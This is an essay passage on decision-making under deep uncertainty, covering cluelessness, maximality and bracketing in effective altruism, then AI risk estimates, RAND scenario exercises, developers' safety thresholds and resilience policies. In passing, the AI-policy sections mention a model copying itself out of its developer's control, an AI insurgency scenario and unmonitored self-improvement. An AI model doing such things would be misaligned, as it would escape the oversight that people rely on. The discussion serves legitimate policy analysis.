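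Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combined this problem with maximality. If even one distribution in your set gives the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children, a higher expected value than the bed nets, you may donate to it instead. Mogensen concluded that many rankings of causes proposed by *effective altruists*, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, conflict with reasonable assumptions about choice under uncertainty. He granted that he could not prove that the credal set must be so wide, and relied largely on intuition to support that claim.

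### A donation in numbers

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give a simplified version with three beneficiaries:

| Donation to | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future generations, if resources run out | Future generations, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

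If you give to Make-A-Wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%. The donation is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6 on every distribution. If you pay for bed nets, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Writing p for that chance, the donation is worth

10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p

which runs from −60 to 15. Bed nets are better if p is below 0.36 and worse if it is above, so neither donation is better on every distribution and maximality permits both. Better bed nets would hardly help. For them to win on every distribution, the benefit to the child would have to be more than 76 instead of 10.

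### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this problem affects every choice made on impartial grounds, meaning for the sake of everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. The reason is unawareness. People have not thought of some of the possible consequences, and they conceive of others only coarsely. "Humanity settles other planets", for example, covers futures that range from wonderful to terrible. The argument has three premises:

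- *Normative*: to be justified in preferring A to B on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- *Conceptual*: if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no basis for expecting your idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
- *Empirical*: people's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

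If all three are true, nobody is justified in preferring any act to another on impartial grounds. People may still have other moral reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

Critics of the normative premise say that some acts are obviously better for the world than others, so an argument that denies this must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive which act has better total consequences, and that they are too complex for intuition to be trustworthy. This reply is convincing for kicking a puppy, which is wrong because it is cruel, whatever its long-run effects. It is less convincing when two acts differ only in how many strangers they save, because the preference for saving more seems to come from impartial concern itself.

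The conceptual premise may imply that people are clueless even in ordinary decisions. People choosing a job cannot list every outcome either, yet they are not clueless about which job to take. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. People know a good deal about how jobs turn out, but much less about what determines the long-run future, and they have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one. This criterion is sensible, though people may disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

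Some people dispute the empirical premise, arguing that the consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one new consequence changes what we should expect of the others, which breaks the symmetry. A reader of *Cluelessness* objects in a comment that anyone who knows the direction of the bias can correct for it, but the argument doesn't assume that the direction is known. A better objection is that an estimate can be zero now even if news is certain to move it later, as with an even bet on a coin toss. This preserves the symmetry only for someone who hasn't yet made any relevant discoveries, and people who think about the long-run future have already made many.

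### Acting on a best guess

A precise Bayesian would put a number on each long-run effect, even a rough one, and choose the act with the highest expected value. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends this with evidence from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018. He had not looked into any of the countries' politics, and no such referendum was scheduled. Over many such questions his average error score was about 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. Someone with a wide credal set might have found no reason to accept even a favourable bet on these questions.

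*Should you go with your best guess?* replies that this record doesn't show how precise credences should be, especially about subjects that are difficult in different ways. Lewis based the 10% estimate mostly on how rarely such events occur, and we have no comparable record for total long-run consequences. DiGiovanni adds that people's guesses about these consequences may be biased by which possibilities happen to occur to them. So although the forecasting record is good evidence for guessing about next year's politics, it is weak evidence for guessing about the whole future.

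*The Learning Trap*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, tries to go beyond intuitions by simulating agents with precise and imprecise probabilities. Such a simulation can show how the agents behave, but its programmer must first decide how the long-run effects work.

Lewis distinguishes *resilient* credences, which further thought would hardly change, from *fragile* ones, which it might change a lot. In his view, simple cluelessness involves resilient credences. For example, no amount of study would tell you whether to donate now or a second later. Complex cluelessness involves fragile ones, and he thinks the right response is often to investigate further before acting, rather than simply writing down a number and acting on it.

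Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 10. It also promotes economic growth, which adds 100 if growth is good in the long run and subtracts 100 if it is bad. If your credence that growth is good is 52%, the donation is worth 10 + 52 − 48 = 14. Now suppose a year's research would move your credence to either 40% or 64%, with equal chances. The donation would then be worth −10 or 38, and you would make it only in the second case, for an average of 19. The research is therefore worth 19 − 14 = 5, even though it would leave you very unsure about growth.

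This advice is useful to anyone who accepts the precise numbers. But if you can't say whether your credence is 30% or 70%, you will also have trouble saying how far research would move it.

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen proposed in 2020 that people use *heuristics*, simple rules that may leave out long-run effects altogether. A rule can be reasonable to use even if nobody can show that each choice it leads to has the best consequences. DiGiovanni objects that an impartial altruist still needs some reason to think the rule tracks total consequences. This objection is fair if the rule is supposed to show which charity is better for the world, but it has less force if the rule is only meant to help people with limited time make ordinary decisions.

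### Setting some effects aside

Many people think you should decide by the effects you can judge and ignore the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this idea *bracketing* and turn it into two procedures. In *bottom-up* bracketing, you add up the effects on only those beneficiaries for whom the same option is better on every probability distribution, or the two options are equal on every one. In *top-down* bracketing, you look for the largest groups whose combined welfare gives a clear comparison, and prefer an option if it is better for all of those groups.

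In the donation case, both procedures are supposed to set future generations aside and choose the bed nets, which do 10 units of good for one child, while Make-A-Wish does 1 unit for the other. With the figures above, neither procedure does this. Paying for bed nets never reduces the chance of depletion below 30%, so Make-A-Wish is at least as good for future generations on every distribution, and usually better. Their interests clearly favor Make-A-Wish, so neither procedure lets you ignore them. The example works if the range starts at 20%, because bed nets might then either raise or lower the chance. Bracketing therefore ignores distant effects only if they could favor either option.

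Bottom-up bracketing can also choose an option that is certain to produce less welfare. Suppose the chance of a state S is completely unknown, and two options affect three people:

| Option | Dana | Emil, if S | Emil, if not S | Faye, if S | Faye, if not S | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is better for Dana. For Emil, A is better only if the chance of S is above two thirds, and for Faye only if it is below one third. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Emil and Faye aside and choose A, although B's total is higher in every state. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that you should prefer an option whose total is higher in every state. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because under it we consider all three people together and choose B.

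Both procedures can rank options in a circle. Here there are only two people, and the chance of S is again unknown:

| Option | Dana | Emil, if S | Emil, if not S |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

X beats Y because Dana does better under X and it is unclear which option is better for Emil. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because Emil gains at least 8 and Dana loses only 2. Kollin and colleagues permit all three when all are available. They avoid money pumps by first discarding any plan that includes a choice worse on every distribution, then bracketing only among the rest. This prevents a sure loss, but the comparison between two options still depends on whose interests are unclear in that pair.

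### The 2026 competition

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the work on bracketing. They awarded three prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

Elliott Thornley, one of the prizewinners, argued that even if DiGiovanni's premises are true, people are justified in preferring some acts to others, because they can randomise between acts. Suppose you can save 100 lives if some claim is true, 100 lives if it is false, or one life for sure, and your credence in the claim runs from below 1% to above 99%. Maximality permits saving the one life, although this is not the best option on any distribution and so is not E-admissible. Tossing a coin to choose between the two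 bets, as with f and g, does better on every distribution, saving 50 lives on average. Similarly, some mixture nearly always beats an act that is not E-admissible.

To apply this, Thornley needed a way to recognise acts that are not best on any distribution. He proposed comparing an act with slight variations of it. You could hardly become convinced by reflection that giving Make-A-Wish $5 is better than giving $4.99 and also better than giving $5.01, so he concluded that some mixture of other acts must be better than giving $5.

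A reader pointed out that this test shows at most that $5 is not strictly better than both neighbours, but an act can also tie for best. In the example with the bets, suppose you could also save 50 lives for sure. This option is never the only best one, but it ties with both bets if the claim has a probability of one half, and no mixture beats it. Thornley accepted the objection and proposed asking directly instead whether reflection could lead you to judge the act at least as good as every alternative, though he admitted that this question is much harder to answer.

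The other half of his proposal, that an act is permissible if it is uniquely best on some distribution in your set, still stands. You can find such an act by maximising expected value with the probabilities you would give if forced to name them. In practice this is close to acting on a best guess. Clifton was not persuaded, because an act that is best on one distribution can be terrible on another, and being best on one seems too little support to override common-sense morality. He also doubted that people could reliably find such acts among the huge number available.

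Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, attacks maximality itself. Suppose an act might prevent a vast amount of torture or, on a single distribution, add a nanosecond of it. Maximality gives no reason to prefer this act to doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence removed the nanosecond, maximality would suddenly require the act. Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees instead. If neither act is better on every distribution, one possible measure is

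degree to which A is better than B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

where the midpoint and half-width describe each act's range of expected values. In the original donation case, the bed nets have a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while Make-A-Wish is worth exactly 6. The degree is (−22.5 − 6) / 37.5 = −0.76, which favours Make-A-Wish fairly strongly. So graded comparisons can break the tie, but they don't necessarily favour the charity with the larger direct benefit.

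Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse the ranking. Vinding gave an example with four distributions:

| Act | Expected values | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both acts, so the difference between them stays the same on every distribution, yet the measure switches from A to B. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, since the background changes what we can expect overall from each act. But it seems a serious fault in a guide for altruists that their choice could depend on events elsewhere that they cannot affect. Other graded measures might avoid this fault, but DiGiovanni's doubt applies to all of them, because the degree is hopelessly vague if the ends of the ranges are.

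*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends the procedure that Kollin and colleagues rejected. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so we should work out what each person's prospects favour before adding anything up. In the case of Dana, Emil and Faye, only Dana has grounds for complaint based on her prospects, and her complaint is against B. If this argument is right, altruism does not require statewise dominance.

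One judge replied by naming whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is Faye if S is true and Emil if it is false, and is certain to be worse off under A. So the verdict may depend on how we identify people. A more practical problem is that our acts affect who will ever exist. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, huge numbers of possible people have interests favoring each option, and the total is unclear again. *Impartial Partially* accepts this, and argues that a theory should give no answer when people's interests really conflict in an unclear way.

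A reader of the essay raised another problem. Suppose you can have a snack now by leaving broken glass in the ground, which will probably injure someone in a century, and the act also has unknown long-run effects. If those effects make it unclear whether the act is good or bad for the injured person overall, bottom-up bracketing implies that you should take the snack. Impartial Partially answers that we may not be clueless about that person's welfare, and that there are separate moral reasons against injuring people. Another reader noted that you may not know whether the snack improves your own life overall either, in which case bracketing gives no guidance.

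### Bracketing moral views

Another version of bracketing, which DiGiovanni calls *metanormative bracketing*, applies to moral views instead of people. Suppose you give 60% of your weight to impartial consequentialism, on which kicking a puppy might be anywhere from 1,000 better to 1,000 worse than not kicking it, and 40% to a view on which kicking it is 10 worse. The weighted average runs from −604 to 596, so it doesn't rank the two acts, even though the second view does. Metanormative bracketing sets aside the view that cannot rank the acts and follows the one that can, which favors not kicking the puppy.

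*Impartial Partially* points out that DiGiovanni's version still works from the top down. A view that has no verdict of its own can affect the choice if adding it to others produces a clear total. The result can also depend on whether you count, say, honesty and loyalty as one view or two. Metanormative bracketing explains well why cluelessness doesn't excuse cruelty, but is less helpful for choosing between charities, because people who accept it may still give very different weights to the views that remain.

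### Near-term or long-term causes?

*Longtermism* is roughly the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter most. Its supporters answer cluelessness by pointing to events that would fix the course of history, such as human extinction. Greaves and William MacAskill think that no reasonable credal set is wide enough to undermine the case for their favourite examples. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. Even if extinction is clearly bad, attempts to prevent it may backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

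The procedures lead to different choices:

| Procedure | Near-term or long-term causes? |
|---|---|
| Maximality | Permits either if the long-run effects are unclear |
| Best guess | Whichever has the higher expected value after counting long-run effects, which often favours long-term causes |
| Lewis's fragile credences | The same, but often after research on the long-run effects that matter most |
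| Heuristics | Near-term causes, if the rule ignores distant effects |
| Bracketing | Near-term causes if future people's interests can be set aside; otherwise often either |
| Thornley's rule | Either, if it is uniquely best on some distribution |
| Vinding's graded comparisons | Research and flexible resources first, then a mixture of both |
| Metanormative bracketing | Depends on the weight given to each moral view; DiGiovanni leans towards near-term causes |

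Lewis and Vinding both favour learning more, and Vinding also recommends building up money and skilled people for better-informed altruists to use later. This approach seems safer than relying on one detailed prediction about the future, because much of its value comes from being able to change course. But DiGiovanni objected in a comment on Vinding's essay that any real attempt to build such resources would also have side effects on the far future, and that these may outweigh the benefit of being able to choose later.

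## How have these methods been applied to AI policy?

Governments that regulate AI have to act while informed people disagree enormously about the risk. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, cites a 2024 study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001.

People still usually express such opinions as single numbers. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The same person may also give different numbers. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) report in *The Problem* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments,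 but has also put the risk above 50% without naming a period.

### Three numbers instead of one

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). In the language of belief functions, C is the belief in a catastrophe and C + I is its plausibility. Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability with the formula

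p = C / (C + N)

Two very different experts can then have the same probability:

| Expert | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four. The second has almost no evidence either way. Suppose a safeguard costs 50 and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. On the first expert's figures, the expected loss without the safeguard is 25, so the safeguard is not worth buying. If we treat the second expert's belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on the probability of catastrophe, the expected loss is anywhere from 0.1 to 99.7. Maximality then permits either choice, while Gamma-maximin requires buying the safeguard.

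The method could also show what people disagree about. Sceptics with the numbers (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) would have a probability of 0.001, and concerned experts with (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) would have one of 0.25. They would agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. The real groups probably disagreed about both. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

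One weakness is that the formula assumes the experts' ignorance would divide between C and N in the same proportions as their knowledge. If we split the second expert's ignorance equally instead, the probability is 0.499. So the two experts agree on a probability only if we use the formula to convert their answers.

Combining several experts is harder. Lohn imagines one who is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on the rule:

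| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, with each expert only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is why the combined belief in the first row is higher than either expert's own. If both experts have read the same articles, the rules count those articles twice. *Logarithmic pooling*, which takes a geometric average of the experts' numbers, suits people who interpret the same evidence differently. That seems closer to the situation of AI experts, who mostly study the same models and read the same papers.

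Lohn accepts that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give such varied results. The three numbers are also guesses about something nobody can measure, and forecasters have had much more practice with probabilities. The two extra questions take little effort to ask and are worth asking, but a government would learn more from the separate answers than from any combined figure.

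### RAND's advice and exercises

RAND developed robust decision making. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (RAND, 2025) lists water, energy and coastal resilience, but not AI, as areas where RAND uses the method. RAND's work on AI has mostly applied the method's general idea without its simulations.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

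They therefore advise governments to sort policies by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and waiting for job losses before helping workers makes sense mainly if it arrives late. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need years to build the capacity to govern such systems, so they cannot wait until the systems exist to start. Building this capacity costs money now but makes later action possible, much as larger foundations allow a sea wall to be raised later.

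Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI systems have already passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy. Their caution about automatic responses is reasonable, but a trigger that leads only to another assessment is easy to ignore.

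RAND has also run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants spend two hours discussing how the US government should respond to an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants' priorities included tougher infrastructure and a response plan drawn up before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the proposals from another exercise.

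In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on a third exercise. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass normal government procedures. This showed which assumption their dispute with other participants depended on, much as scenario discovery did for terrorism insurance. Such exercises show how people react to a single future, so they cannot measure how often a policy would fail across hundreds of futures.

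### Two billion policies, three stories

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searches a huge number of policy combinations but very few futures. It studies three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the remedies, including 31 for political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. Those 31 remedies can be combined in 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, ways.

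The futures were three short stories for each harm, which GPT-4 had written in 2024 and set in the United States about five years ahead. For each combination of remedies that the program tried, a language model rewrote the stories as if those policies were in force. A model trained to imitate the public's ratings then scored how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. The program gave each combination the score

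α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

and used a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far, to look for high scores. The researchers rated the costs themselves and agreed with one another only moderately.

With equal weights, the program selected a few cheap and popular policies. When reducing harm had the most weight, it selected many more, and more varied, policies, as one would expect when cost counts for less. The study shows how the choice depends on values, but it hardly tests robustness, because Barnett and colleagues varied the weights and not the assumptions about how AI develops or how people respond to a law. The scores also measure how much less harmful a story seems, as the researchers stress, so a policy can score well because a language model can easily write a happier ending.

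*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) resembles a stress test. It simulates an organisation that uses a rule to adjust an AI system's authority as evidence about its reliability comes in, and tests the rule on systems that are unreliable, noisy, improving or reliable. The rule reduced a system's authority when its behaviour got worse. But the study covers only these four conditions inside one organisation, and does not include laws or competition between companies.

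No published study seems to have simulated AI policies on the scale that the Bureau of Reclamation did for the Colorado River, where it ran each set of rules through 1,200 futures. The forum proposal *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* calls for simulations on that scale, and its author knew of nobody working on them for AI governance.

### Safety thresholds as triggers

AI developers already have something like an adaptive plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits these frameworks with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to withhold a model if the safeguards are missing.

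As with the Thames Barrier, a trigger has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a 16-hour hacking task alone, and suitable safeguards take six months to build:

| Time for the length of task to double | Length of task at which work must start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 hours |
| 3 months | 4 hours |
| 2 months | 2 hours |
| 1 month | 15 minutes |

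A developer that sets the threshold at four hours is therefore safe only if progress is no faster than one doubling every three months.

Test results can also be inconclusive, so a plan needs a rule for that case as well as for a clear pass or fail. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, says the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether models reach such thresholds. If the report is right, the dismantling shows how much a voluntary plan depends on the company that wrote it.

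Mengesha mainly criticizes the frameworks because each covers one company and treats each hazard separately. None has a clear trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or for psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. Anthropic's policy also lets the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without those safeguards. This adapts the plan to new circumstances, but makes it less strict just when the danger has grown.

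State laws add signposts outside the companies. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes the two main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The reports could reveal patterns that no single company would see. But they arrive after something has gone wrong, and the duty to report does not commit the state to any particular response:

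| An adaptive plan needs | Developers' thresholds | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Something to monitor | Test results, before release | Incidents, after they happen |
| A value that prompts action | Yes, but tests may be inconclusive | Only for the report itself |
| Time to act | If the threshold is low enough | For later incidents, not the first |
| Someone who must act | The developer, under rules it can change | The developer must report |

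Mengesha proposes a public register to fill some of these gaps. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in a range of scenarios, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Each would then know what to expect from the others. However, companies have reasons to resist commitments that reduce their freedom, and some crises will not resemble any scenario on the register.

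### The case for resilience

Policies that help whatever happens would avoid much of this difficulty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of AI risk, because nobody has records of similar past events or an exact model from which to derive them. They instead recommend *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm when shocks occur, and prefer policies that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if their own view of AI proved wrong.

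Their examples differ in how well they pass this test:

| Policy | If people can keep control of AI | If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Wide access to powerful models | Helps | May make control harder |
| Limiting powerful models to a few developers | Concentrates power | May help |

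The first row passes even Bewley's strict test for leaving the status quo, provided the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in every case. The test gives no way to choose between the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor favour cautiously widening access for now and being ready to change course, a position that depends on their own forecast.

People with very different forecasts accept some of the same policies, and their agreement is better evidence that those policies are robust than a list from one side. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) presents recommendations shared by people who see AI as a normal technology and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. These include keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, conducting independent audits, and preventing AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring.

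The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that recovering and adapting take time. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI with human-level abilities would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, and that the expected result of building superintelligence with current methods is human extinction, which would leave no chance to try again. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, though this is an early result that better agents could overturn.

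A threshold calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose the policies have these values:

| Policy | If there is time to adapt | If there is not |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience alone | 10 | 0 |
| Resilience and restrictions on building powerful AI | 5 | 100 |

Adding restrictions is better if the chance of having no time to adapt is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. If we use the two groups' estimates of catastrophe as rough estimates of that chance, the concerned group should want restrictions and the sceptics should not. But Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the figure of 100. They think that limiting powerful AI to a few developers is unenforceable and creates single points of failure, so it might make a catastrophe more likely. If restrictions achieved nothing even when there was no time to adapt, resilience alone would be at least as good at every probability. The two sides therefore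 also disagree about what restrictions would do, and they could still disagree about that if they agreed on a probability.

### The missing models

Simulations could help with AI policy questions only if people trusted them to show a policy's effects. Engineers know how water moves through the Colorado River's dams, even though they can't predict the rain. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how a licensing rule would change what AI companies build, or how a more capable model would change the number of successful cyberattacks.

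The best-known models of AI progress mostly forecast when a capability will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that these models are usually built by a single team or individual, that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results, and that some inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The models may also leave out something important, as the Channel Tunnel forecasts did.

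The methods look more usable for narrower questions, such as whether hospitals could cope with an engineered epidemic or whether a power grid could withstand a wave of automated attacks. Planners already have models of hospitals and grids, and could treat AI's contribution as one more uncertain input. Even then, it would be better for several groups to build separate models. As *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* points out, if many think tanks adapted the same model, their plans would be more likely to fail together.
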